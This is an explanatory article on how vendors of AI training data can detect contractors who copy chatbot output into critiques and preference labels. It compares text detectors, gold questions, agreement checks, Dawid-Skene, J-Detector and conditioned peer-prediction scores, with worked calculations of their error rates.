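Jabarian and Imas recommend choosing the highest acceptable false-positive rate and then setting the detector's cutoff to meet it. To check the result, a vendor needs texts it knows were written by humans. If the detector flags none of 300 such texts, the vendor can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the vendor would need the detector to flag none of about 30,000. Jabarian and Imas tried a limit of 0.01%, but their 1,992 human passages were too few to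 verify a rate that low.

### When an honest person is flagged

Vendors do sometimes remove people by mistake, as Scale AI did, though not necessarily for suspected AI use.

A person accused of using a chatbot may need drafts and notes to clear their name. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a university case in which Turnitin's detector flagged a student's paper. The teacher, Hahn, arranged a video call to ask how the student had written it. The student immediately showed him drafts and annotated reading material, and Hahn concluded that the detector was wrong. The same detector also flagged most of another student's paper, although Hahn had worked with that student on the outline and drafts.

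Many contractors would find it harder to defend themselves. Someone who types a critique straight into a vendor's form may have no drafts, and the reviewer has probably never met them. On OpenAI projects, reviewers must not reveal why they suspect AI, so an honest contractor can't respond to the evidence. Mercor didn't explain in its statement to Cox what counts as confirmed AI use.

A vendor could keep its detection methods private and still ask the contractor to explain the work. Someone who wrote a rubric should be able to say why it includes a particular requirement. A poor explanation wouldn't prove chatbot use, especially if the vendor asks weeks later, but a good one could prevent a wrongful dismissal.

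### Should reviewers be allowed to use detectors?

The best AI detectors are now reliable on a few hundred words of unedited English. The instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects ban detectors as unreliable, which was true of those Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 and is still true of many free ones. But on a few hundred words of unedited English, Pangram appears to wrongly flag human writing less often than most of the individual skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' study did. Reviewers who rely only on their own judgement may therefore accuse more honest people than they would with a good detector.

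Vendors still have good reason to stop individual reviewers from choosing their own detectors. One reviewer might paste a critique into Pangram while another uses a free tool that flags almost everything, and both might treat the result as decisive. A vendor could avoid this by testing one detector on its own kinds of task and running it centrally on texts long enough for it to assess. Reviewers could then examine flagged work more closely, and the vendor could require further evidence before dismissing anyone.

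## Why is AI use harder to detect when the work is choosing between two answers?

When a contractor lets a chatbot choose between two answers, the developer receives only an "A" or a "B", just as it would from someone who had read both, and has no writing to examine. The chatbot often makes the choice the contractor would have made anyway. When it doesn't, the label still doesn't look wrong, because honest people disagree about a quarter of the time. A vendor can look for patterns across many labels, but it may find the same patterns in the work of honest people who happen to make similar choices to the chatbot's.

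### One bit and no style

A choice between two answers holds one bit of information if both were equally likely to be picked, and less if one was the clear favourite. The developer learns only which answer was picked. A written critique also shows the writer's word choice, word order and punctuation, and a chatbot's habits can appear in all of these. Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary AI detectors don't suit labels because labels lack this text.

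Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, collected 207 survey responses from Mechanical Turk workers and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. Spammers were easiest to spot from their answers to the required free-text questions. They might have gone unnoticed in a task that consisted only of ratings.

Strength ratings hold a little more information than a choice between two answers. The six-point scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, holds up to 2.6 bits. Raters can also develop habits in how they use the scale. Scale AI's contractors on that project tended to give firm ratings, while Translated's more often called one answer only slightly better. The researchers suspect that the vendors trained their contractors differently, though the prompts differed too.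 An unusual pattern of ratings may therefore come from a vendor's training rather than from a chatbot. Developers lose even this evidence when they reduce the ratings to "A" or "B". When Li and colleagues did so, the F1 of their detector for such ratings fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

### How often do models choose as people do?

A label copied from an AI can only look odd if people would have chosen differently, and often they wouldn't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with people's. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81%. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

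Newer studies cover a wider range of work. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work from their own occupations, and the researchers trained an automated grader to do the same. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators and two LLM judges each read 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system the user would find more satisfying.

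| Source | What they compared | Human–human agreement | Human–model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Chatbot answers | 81% | 85% |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% | 66% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | 56% | 72% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Dialogues, ties excluded | 65% | 76% |

The 72% figure makes the model look better than a fair comparison would, because it measures agreement with the majority of several people, which is less erratic than one person's choice. In a fairer comparison, the researchers removed one person at a time and checked whether that person or the model agreed more often with the remaining people. The model did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons.

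In the dialogue study, both annotators agreed with each other against a judge in only seven or eight of the 175 pairs (fewer than one in 20), so a third contractor who copied all of that judge's labels would rarely have stood out. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in preference data, where GPT-4's labels shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other.

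Some models are much worse than others at matching human preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority preference of three experts on 75% of samples, but Claude-4-Sonnet did so on only 50%. The task matters too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models on human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of all eight matched people's labels less well than a single model that the researchers had trained on human preferences. The eight models' choices evidently failed to reflect part of people's taste, and labels that a contractor copied from them could have had the same flaw. A vendor would notice this only if it had honest labels for comparison.

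If a contractor copies a chatbot's choice but would have picked the same answer alone, the label is the same either way, so no method that uses only the labels can detect the copying.

### How often do honest people disagree?

Honest contractors don't always agree, so a single odd label isn't grounds for suspicion. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers had contractors from Scale AI pick the best of four texts. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with Scale AI's contractors even less, on 38% of items in one task and 46% in another. The researchers acknowledged that this disagreement made it harder for Scale AI to check its contractors' work.

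Choosing between two texts is easier, but people still often disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported nearly the same rate for the InstructGPT contractors who produced training data, and 77% for a second group hired without a screening test.

The summarisation researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Some of their disagreement before discussion therefore probably came from one person spotting an error that another had missed, although people can also talk each other into a shared opinion. Contractors who work alone don't have these discussions, so the disagreements a vendor sees are a mix of oversights and differences in taste.

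Percentages also overstate agreement, because two people who never read the answers would still agree on about half the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two contractors agree on 73% of items and each picks the first answer half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 0.23/0.50, or 0.46. If each instead picks the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and the same 73% gives a κ of 0.16. *Rating Roulette* (2025) used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, on human judges' choices in the MT-Bench data. Raw agreement was 83%, while alpha was 0.48.

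For datasets with strength ratings, researchers often measure agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, which penalises opposite extremes far more heavily than a difference of one step. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two datasets of human preferences, but the figure for *HelpSteer3-Preference* is 0.89, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

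Much of that difference comes from filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement before and after filtering for an earlier dataset from the same project. Three to five contractors rated each pair, and their raw ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.49. The researchers then kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. Kappa rose to 0.84, and to 0.88 when they also dropped pairs whose ratings averaged out to a tie. This filtering is reasonable for training data, because a reward model can learn little from a pair on which raters disagree. But a vendor that took 0.88 as the normal level of agreement would suspect many honest contractors.

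### How many labels would it take to catch a copier?

Since a single label reveals so little, a vendor has to accumulate evidence. Suppose it suspects that contractors are copying from a particular model. It runs that model on the same pairs and counts how often each contractor agrees with it. Say that honest contractors agree with the model on 70% of items and full-time copiers on 90%. (Copiers fall short of 100% because a chatbot can give a different verdict when someone asks it about the same pair twice.)

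An agreement is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, times as likely from a copier as from an honest contractor. A disagreement is 0.1/0.3, or one third, as likely. To combine the evidence from many labels, the vendor multiplies these ratios together or, more conveniently, adds their logarithms. For a agreements and d disagreements, the total is:

a × ln(0.9/0.7) + d × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.251a − 1.099d

A contractor who agrees with the model on 54 of 60 items has a total log-likelihood ratio of 6.98. Since e^6.98 is about 1,070, a copier is about 1,070 times as likely as an honest contractor to produce this record.

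The same formula gives the number of labels a vendor should expect to need. A full-time copier agrees 90% of the time, so each label adds this much on average:

0.9 × 0.2513 − 0.1 × 1.0986 ≈ 0.1163

Evidence of 1,000 to 1 requires a total of ln(1,000), or 6.91. Dividing that by 0.1163 gives about 59 labels, which is about ten hours' work at the ten minutes per comparison that *WebGPT*'s contractors took.

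Contractors who copy only some of the time are far harder to catch. Someone who copies a quarter of their labels agrees with the model on 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 70%, or 75% of items. To test for this, the vendor compares 75% with 70%:

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.70) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.30) ≈ 0.00616

Each label now adds about a nineteenth as much evidence, so reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about 1,120 labels on average. At ten minutes per label, that is more than a month of full-time work, and three quarters of the labels would be honest.

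As with text detectors, the probability that a contractor copied depends on how common copying is. If 2% of contractors copy, evidence that is 1,000 times as likely from a contractor who copied as from one who didn't raises the probability from 2% to about 95%. That might justify a closer look, or even a dismissal, if the assumptions behind the calculation held.

### Honest people who share the model's taste

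The calculation assumes that every honest contractor agrees with the model on exactly 70% of items, but real rates vary. An honest contractor who tends to prefer the answers the model chooses might agree with it on 75% of items, the same rate as someone who copies a quarter of the time. After about 1,120 labels, the vendor would have, on average, 1,000-to-1 evidence that this honest contractor was copying.

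More labels make this worse, because the test for part-time copying tends to accumulate evidence against anyone who agrees with the model on more than about 72.5% of items, whatever the reason. If honest contractors' agreement rates followed a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, about one in five would be above 72.5%. With enough labels, the test would flag nearly all of that fifth.

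The test for full-time copying is much less likely to flag an honest contractor, because its tipping point is about 81%. With the same standard deviation, fewer than one honest contractor in 10,000 would exceed it. If the standard deviation were five points instead, about one in 90 would.

No one appears to have published this spread for commercial contractors, but there are reasons to expect a wide one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, contractors' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient contractors on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between answers widened, so a contractor whose batch contains many lopsided pairs will look more like a copier than a colleague whose pairs are close will. A vendor can correct for this by comparing contractors on the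 same pairs, but that doesn't correct for differences in taste or skill. When one answer contains an error, a careful expert and a good model will both tend to reject it, so the best contractors may agree with the model more often than average ones do.

The vendor must also guess which model the contractor used. The models in *LLMAdBench* agreed with one another on roughly 70% of items, the same rate as for the honest contractors in the example above. If a contractor copied from one model and the vendor checked against another, the contractor could look honest. Researchers have built scoring rules that handle some of these difficulties better than simply counting agreements, but those rules also depend on the vendor's choice of model.

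### Accurate, careful and human

Vendors had ways to check labels long before chatbots. Separating three things a buyer may want to verify helps show what these checks can still do. A label is accurate if it picks the better answer or, when the choice is purely a matter of taste, the answer most people would pick. It is careful if the contractor read both answers properly before choosing. It is human if the choice reflects the contractor's own judgement.

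A label can be accurate, human or careful without having the other two qualities. A contractor who copies from a good model may submit accurate labels without reading the answers. A tired contractor who skims the answers submits labels that are human but not careful. Someone who reads closely and has unusual taste submits human, careful labels that most people would disagree with. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also separates the question of whether a model's labels are correct from the question of whether they could pass for a person's.

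A contractor can also take some care over a label and still submit the model's opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied 410 crowdworkers doing subjective labelling tasks, some of whom saw a model's suggested labels. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which shifted their labels towards the model's, and they reported more confidence in their work. Grading models against these labels raised some F1 scores by as much as 0.56 compared with grading against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. A contractor who reads both answers and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion may be influenced in the same way.

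Whether a buyer needs human labels or just accurate ones depends on how it will use them. A developer that wants to know which of two answers contains a mistake may need only accurate labels. A developer checking whether its LLM judge matches human opinion needs labels from people, including those who disagree with the majority.

### Gold questions

Gold questions are items with known answers that the vendor mixes in with the rest to test accuracy. The vendor removes contractors who get too many wrong. This works very well against people who click at random. Someone guessing on 20 gold questions with two choices each has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right.

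Checking contractors on items with clear answers works poorly against those who copy from AI, because models also get those items right. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, people and an automated rater checked finished work against specific factual requirements, such as whether a calculated value was correct. People agreed with each other on 99.8% of these checks, and the automated rater agreed with people on 96.2%.

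Suppose a chatbot is right on 96.2% of a vendor's gold questions and the pass mark is 18 out of 20. A contractor who copies every answer has a 96% chance of passing, while an honest contractor who gets 90% of such questions right has only a 68% chance.

A vendor could try to avoid this by using closer pairs, on which people and models are more likely to differ, but it would then need to know the right answers. The researchers who worked with Scale AI in 2019 supplied about 100 of their own example comparisons to explain the task, yet they agreed with one another on only about 60% of such items. Gold questions based on one researcher's choices would test whether contractors shared that researcher's taste.

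### Agreement with other contractors

When there is no answer key, vendors can compare contractors with one another. If four people rate the same pairs and one rarely agrees with the other three, that is useful evidence that the person was careless or misunderstood the instructions, as long as the other three are honest. High agreement is much weaker evidence that a label came from a human.

In the dialogue study, two annotators agreed with each other on 65% of items, while an AI judge and an annotator agreed on 76%. A contractor who copied an AI judge's choices would therefore have agreed with honest colleagues more often than they agreed with one another, and a vendor that ranked contractors by agreement would have ranked the copier first.

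Kappa doesn't solve the problem, because it corrects only for agreement expected by chance. In the same study, kappa was 0.30 between the annotators and 0.53 on average between annotators and judges, again with ties excluded. By this measure too, the copier would have agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other.

Filtering by agreement can also remove honest ratings. Suppose five contractors rate a pair of answers on the HelpSteer scale, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive numbers the second. Two honest contractors give −1 and 1, and three who copied from the same chatbot all give 2. A vendor that keeps the three most similar ratings, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2-Preference, would discard both honest ratings and keep the three copies, which agree perfectly.

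### The Dawid-Skene model

A more sophisticated check estimates each contractor's reliability and the right answers together. Dawid and Skene published the standard version in 1979. It gives each contractor a confusion matrix, a table of how often they report each answer for each possible true answer. For two-way choices, the table might show that a contractor reports "A" on 90% of the items where A is better and on 20% of the items where B is better.

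Nobody knows the true answers or the error rates at the start, so the method alternates between estimating the two. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each worker's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to workers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The weighting can overturn a majority vote. Suppose one worker, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the support for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, and the support for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The method therefore gives A a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%.

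This is possible because the method assumes that workers' errors are independent once the true answer is known. It therefore treats close agreement between workers as a sign of accuracy, which favors copiers. In the earlier majority-vote example, three of the five raters copied from one chatbot, and each of the five was right on 70% of items. The three copiers always won the vote, so the method would start from their answers and rate them as 100% accurate. It would rate the two honest raters as only 58% accurate, because they matched the chatbot on 58% of items. Repeating the steps wouldn't help, because the copiers, rated as perfect, would keep deciding the answers.

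Zhang and colleagues tested simple agreement and Dawid-Skene on a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Two ordinary labellers and two experts, all from Prolific, had rated each comparison. The researchers replaced some of these people with simulated cheaters, including up to 20% who copied GPT-4's label on every item. Others guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers then used each method to score everyone's reliability.

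Simple agreement had an average AUC of 0.65 for distinguishing the cheaters from the original labellers, and Dawid-Skene had 0.68. In the worst tenth of the simulations, the AUCs were about 0.4 or lower, so the methods rated a cheater as more reliable than an honest person more often than not. Dawid-Skene worked well when there were few copiers and got worse as their number grew.

These averages cover all three kinds of cheater. Traditional methods handle random guessers better than copiers, so the results for copiers alone were probably worse. But some of the original labellers may have been careless or dishonest too, which would make any method look less accurate than it is.

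### Time per task

The time a contractor spends on each label is evidence of how carefully they read, but it doesn't show whether they used AI. On average, a contractor on *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to read about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each. That is roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. Someone who submits such labels every 20 seconds can't be reading everything, but they could be guessing or always choosing the longer answer rather than asking a chatbot.

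A normal completion time is even weaker evidence about AI use, because contractors can wait before submitting. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of Mechanical Turk workers said that when a task had a minimum time, they spent the remainder on other things. The researchers quote a worker who made lunch and checked messages before submitting a survey that warned against rushing. In the same survey, 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work based on time unless the speed is humanly impossible.

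Using a model doesn't always save time either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowdworkers who saw suggested labels were no faster than those who didn't, even though they adopted many of the suggestions. An expert who spots a fatal error in the first paragraph may finish sooner than a contractor who pastes both answers into a chatbot and waits for a reply.

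## Can AI-made choices be found from the labels alone?

AI-made choices can't be found reliably from the labels alone if each label is a simple choice between two answers. A model's detailed ratings are often easy to tell from a person's, but a single choice reveals much less. Two methods have had some success. J-Detector, developed by Li and colleagues, looks for preferences typical of a model, such as favoring complex answers. A scoring rule by Zhang and colleagues looks for agreement between workers that a model's labels can't explain. Neither team tested its method on real contractors who had cheated.

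### How J-Detector works

J-Detector estimates whether a person or a model made a judgement, using only the ratings and the rated answers. Suppose a contractor compares two stories about a wise frog and rates them 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, meaning the second story is better. J-Detector combines that rating with two descriptions of the stories.

J-Detector describes the stories in two ways. One uses simple measurements, such as length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, sentence complexity and the frequency of hedging words like "possibly". When a contractor compares two stories, J-Detector also uses the differences between their measurements, such as how many more words one has than the other. The other description comes from a language model, Qwen3-8B, which compares the stories on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness and gives its own overall rating. LLM judges tend to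 share biases, so a contractor whose choices keep matching Qwen3-8B's may be copying from another model.

Li and colleagues train a classifier on human and AI-made judgements described in this way. (They tried three standard classifiers, each of which combines many decision trees.) For each judgement, the classifier produces a number z, which is higher the more AI-made the judgement looks. To assess a group of k judgements, J-Detector adds these numbers up:

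score = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k

If z is the logarithm of the odds that a model made the judgement, a label with a z of 0.2 has a 55% probability of being AI-made. The z scores of four such labels add up to 0.8, which gives a probability of 69% for the group, and those of sixteen add up to 3.2, which gives 96%. These probabilities hold only if half of all groups of labels are AI-made and each label is independent evidence.

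Adding up the numbers also works best when all the labels in a group have the same source. Suppose a contractor copied four of 16 labels, and each copied label contributed 0.2 while each honest one contributed −0.2. The total would be −1.6, which puts the probability of AI use at only 17%.

### Five ratings reveal more than one

Li and colleagues tested J-Detector on human judgements from four public datasets and on judgements of the same kinds of material by 20 language models. In the main test, the detector classified each group of four judgements as coming from people or from a model. The table compares its best results with those of two ordinary text classifiers that received the ratings written out as text, with or without the answers.

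| Dataset | What people judged | Aspects rated | Best text classifier (F1) | J-Detector (F1) | J-Detector (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Single chatbot answers | 5 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| NeurIPS reviews | Research papers | 5 | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| ANTIQUE | Relevance of answers to a question | 1 | 0.306 | 0.854 | 0.933 |
| HelpSteer3 | Pairs of chatbot answers | 1 | 0.545 | 0.740 | 0.770 |

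On the two datasets with five ratings per judgement, the text classifiers did almost as well as J-Detector, even without the material being judged. The ratings themselves evidently showed which judgements came from models. Five ratings from 0 to 4 can form 3,125 combinations, and people and models may tend to give different ones. When the researchers kept only one of the five ratings in each peer review, J-Detector's F1 fell from 0.972 to 0.723.

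The near-perfect result on HelpSteer2 may be partly due to the prompt Li and colleagues gave the models, which names the five qualities to rate, such as coherence and verbosity, but doesn't define them. A contractor who pasted a project's full guidelines into a chatbot might get ratings much closer to those of honest contractors.

HelpSteer3 is the closest of the four datasets to ordinary preference labelling, and it gave the worst results. Its F1 was 0.74, but a detector that flags every group would get 0.67 on a test where half the groups are AI-made. Flagging every group can't inflate AUROC, which was 0.77, well above chance but far below the near-perfect figures for five ratings.

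A difference in format may even have made AI-made choices easier to detect in HelpSteer3. Its contractors rated pairs on a six-point scale with no tie, while the models could answer 0 if the two answers were about the same. If the human labels included few ties, a tie would suggest that a model made the choice, regardless of which kinds of answers that model tends to favor.

Asking a language model to spot AI-made judgements worked less well than J-Detector. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the judgements and, in some tests, a list of patterns that distinguish people from models. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

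*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey of research on LLM judges, says J-Detector can reliably distinguish AI-made judgements across multiple datasets. This fairly describes J-Detector's results on detailed ratings but overstates its results on HelpSteer3.

### More labels and finer scales

J-Detector improves as it gets more labels from the same source. On HelpSteer3, its F1 rose from 0.639 for single labels to 0.850 for groups of 16. At that group size, removing the simple measurements of the answers lowered F1 by 5.3%, and removing both these and Qwen3-8B's ratings of the answers lowered it by 12.3%.

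Li and colleagues summarise these effects in a formula:

detectability = 1 − e^(−β × m × d × ln S × Δ²)

Here m is the number of judgements in the group, d is the number of ratings in each judgement, and S is the number of points on the scale. Δ measures the difference between the distributions of people's ratings and the model's, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. β is a constant that depends on the dataset and the model.

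According to this formula, a vendor with plain "A" or "B" labels needs about 2.8 times as many labels as a vendor with seven-point ratings, because ln 7 is about 2.8 times ln 2. If a better model halves Δ, a vendor needs four times as many. The 2.8 figure is probably too low, because merging the points of a scale can hide differences between people and models, which reduces Δ as well as S. This may be why J-Detector's F1 fell by 0.15 when the researchers merged HelpSteer3's ratings. A developer that plans to simplify its ratings before training should therefore keep the originals for checking.

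The formula also treats every rating as separate evidence, but five ratings of the same answer probably overlap, since someone who finds an answer incorrect will often find it unhelpful too.

Where contractors write justifications, J-Detector can supplement a text detector. In a test on peer reviews with 15% of the texts hidden, the text detector scored 90.5%, J-Detector 86.2% and the two together 99.3%. With only 60 training examples, which is closer to what a vendor would have when starting a new project, the combination scored 74.6% and the text detector alone 67.2%. Each review had several ratings, so a single preference label would probably add less.

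### Better models are harder to detect

A contractor who chooses a better chatbot is also harder to catch. Among the 20 models that Li and colleagues tested, larger ones were generally harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family. Commercial models tended to be harder to detect than open ones, and models built for reasoning or judging were harder to detect than standard ones. Detectability also fell as a model's score rose on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers' explanation is that models trained to match human preferences also judge more like people.

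None of the tested models is newer than 2025. If the pattern has continued, today's chatbots will be harder to detect than those in the benchmark.

The main results also don't cover contractors who use different chatbots. When the researchers mixed judgements from up to ten models, J-Detector's F1 on HelpSteer2 fell from 0.998 to 0.669, even though its training data contained the same mixture. It fell much less on the NeurIPS reviews, where the models seem to have shared more of their biases. If a vendor's contractors use several chatbots, a nearly perfect detector could therefore become nearly useless, even with five ratings per answer.

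*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* tests whether a model can pass as one of the annotators by replacing human labels with the model's and measuring how much agreement in the group changes. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact's fact-checking data (p = 0.155). Because this is an equivalence test, a low p-value is evidence that the model and the people are interchangeable, while a high one means only that the test couldn't establish this. Film ratings, like many preference labels, are a matter of taste, so subjective questions don't necessarily expose a model.

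*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models, 165 crowdworkers and other human annotators on text-labelling tasks from published research. The models' agreement with the other annotators closely tracked those annotators' agreement with one another, and both fell on less reliable tasks. The crowdworkers' agreement with the annotators was consistently lower. On tasks like these, a vendor that treated unusual labels as a sign of AI would be more likely to suspect the crowdworkers than the models.

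### Peer prediction

Unlike J-Detector, which must learn from examples of AI-made judgements, peer prediction needs no training because it scores each worker by how their answers relate to other workers' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005 as a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Zhang and colleagues build on a 2016 version called correlated agreement, which gives workers credit for agreeing on the same item and subtracts credit for agreeing on different items.

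The subtraction stops people from earning a high score by always giving the most common answer. Suppose workers label messages as toxic or not, and honest workers call 5% of them toxic. Two honest workers both say "toxic" on 2% of messages, both say "not toxic" on 92% and disagree on 6%, so they agree 94% of the time. Someone who always says "not toxic" without reading agrees with an honest worker 95% of the time, so they would score higher without the subtraction.

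Correlated agreement reverses the order by subtracting how often two workers' labels match on different messages from how often they match on the same message. Two honest workers' labels on different messages match 90.5% of the time by chance (0.05² + 0.95²), so honest workers score 0.94 − 0.905, or 0.035. The person who never reads agrees 95% of the time whether the messages are the same or different, and so scores 0.

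However, this version can't catch people who copy from a chatbot. It scores two contractors by how often their labels match on the same item, minus how often they match on different items. A chatbot's labels depend on the item, so two copiers score high. If their labels match 90% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, they score 0.40. Honest contractors whose labels match 73% and 50% of the time would score only 0.23.

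### Removing the chatbot's opinion

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by having the vendor generate labels with a model and then score contractors only on the agreement that those labels don't explain. They call the result the conditioned correlated-agreement score. For two-way choices, the vendor calculates it as follows:

1. Have a model label the items, and sort them by its answer, "A" or "B".
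2. For each item a contractor labelled, randomly pick a colleague who labelled it too. Add a point if their labels match.
3. Randomly pick an item with the same model answer that the colleague labelled. Subtract a point if the colleague's label there matches the contractor's label on the first item.
4. Average the points within each set of items, then average the two sets, weighting each by its share of all items.

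Consider only the items where the model says "A". Suppose two honest contractors both say "A" on 60% of them, both say "B" on 20% and disagree on the other 20%. They agree on the same item 80% of the time. Each says "A" on 70% of these items overall, so their labels on different items match 58% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The score is 0.80 − 0.58, or 0.22. A contractor who copies the model labels all of these items "A". An honest colleague labels 70% of them "A", so their labels match 70% of the time, whether compared on the same item or different ones.

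| Pair of contractors | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest contractors | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| A copier and an honest contractor | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Honest contractors score well because they tend to overrule the model on the same items. For example, two of them might both notice that a story's ending contradicts its beginning. Two contractors who copy the model's choices agree on everything, but their agreement gives the vendor no information beyond what it already has from its own model.

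Strength ratings need a looser definition of agreement, since a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale may express nearly the same opinion. The method therefore learns from the data which ratings go together. For ratings h and l on items that the model labels k, it calculates:

Δ = P(h and l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k)

Δ is how often two workers give a particular pair of ratings to the same item, minus how often they would do so by chance. The two ratings count as agreeing if Δ is positive.

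### Part-time copiers

A contractor who copies only some labels gets a score in between. In the example, if they copy a quarter of their labels and judge the rest honestly, their expected score with an honest colleague is three quarters of 0.22, or 0.165.

That difference is hard to see in a typical amount of work. The workers in the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues used had labelled about 180 items each. With that many labels, each compared with one random colleague's, the score in the example has a standard error of about 0.05. This is small enough to distinguish 0.22 from 0, but not to distinguish 0.22 reliably from 0.165. Comparing each label with those of every available colleague would reduce the error somewhat. Honest contractors also differ in skill and taste, which spreads their scores further.

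### The test on preference labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the score in the same simulations in which simple agreement and the Dawid-Skene model performed poorly. The simulations were based on 10,461 comparisons. Up to a fifth of the workers in them copied every label from an AI model, and others cheated without using one.

When the copiers used GPT-4, the conditioned score distinguished them from the original workers with an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of the simulations, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while the alternatives' AUCs were 0.45 or lower, which is worse than chance. The conditioned score's consistency across simulations matters to a vendor that doesn't know how many of its contractors are cheating or how.

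The results were different when the copiers used weaker models:

| Copiers' model | Simple agreement | Dawid-Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Dawid-Skene did at least as well as the new method against all four weaker models, probably because their labels were less like people's, so the copiers stood out as poor workers. On these labels, the new method had a clear advantage only against GPT-4, the strongest of the five models and the closest to what a contractor would use today.

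Another dataset contained 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. When the copiers used GPT-4, the conditioned score beat ordinary correlated agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02. When they used Mistral, Gemma or Phi, it beat the best alternative by 0.09 to 0.12 on the offensive and toxic labels, but did only about as well as simple agreement on the hateful ones. The improvement therefore depends on both the task and the copiers' model.

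The vendor doesn't need to label every item with a model to use this method. In nearly all the tests, labelling half the items was enough for it to do better than ordinary correlated agreement, and labelling a fifth was sometimes enough.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of workers. A model gets credit when its answer helps another model predict what others answered. This may be useful for training and evaluating models, but the paper doesn't test whether peer prediction catches contractors who use AI.

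### What the score assumes

In the worked example, the vendor's model and the copiers always give the same answer. In reality, a chatbot may choose "A" for the vendor and "B" for two contractors who ask about the same pair. Suppose that, where the vendor's model says "A", two copiers both get "A" on 85% of items, both get "B" on 5% and get different answers on 10%. Their answers match 90% of the time on the same item, and 82% of the time when one copier's answer on one item is compared with the other's answer on a different item. They therefore score 0.08 instead of 0.

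To guarantee that no one benefits from any form of cheating, Zhang and colleagues need this leftover agreement to be close to zero. They assume that once the vendor's model label is known, a copied label reveals almost nothing more about the right answer. They also assume that two copied labels are almost unrelated to each other. They tested these assumptions by collecting three independent sets of labels from each of the five models, and neither held. Even when the vendor's labels came from the copiers' own model, the leftover agreement was usually greater than random answers would produce.

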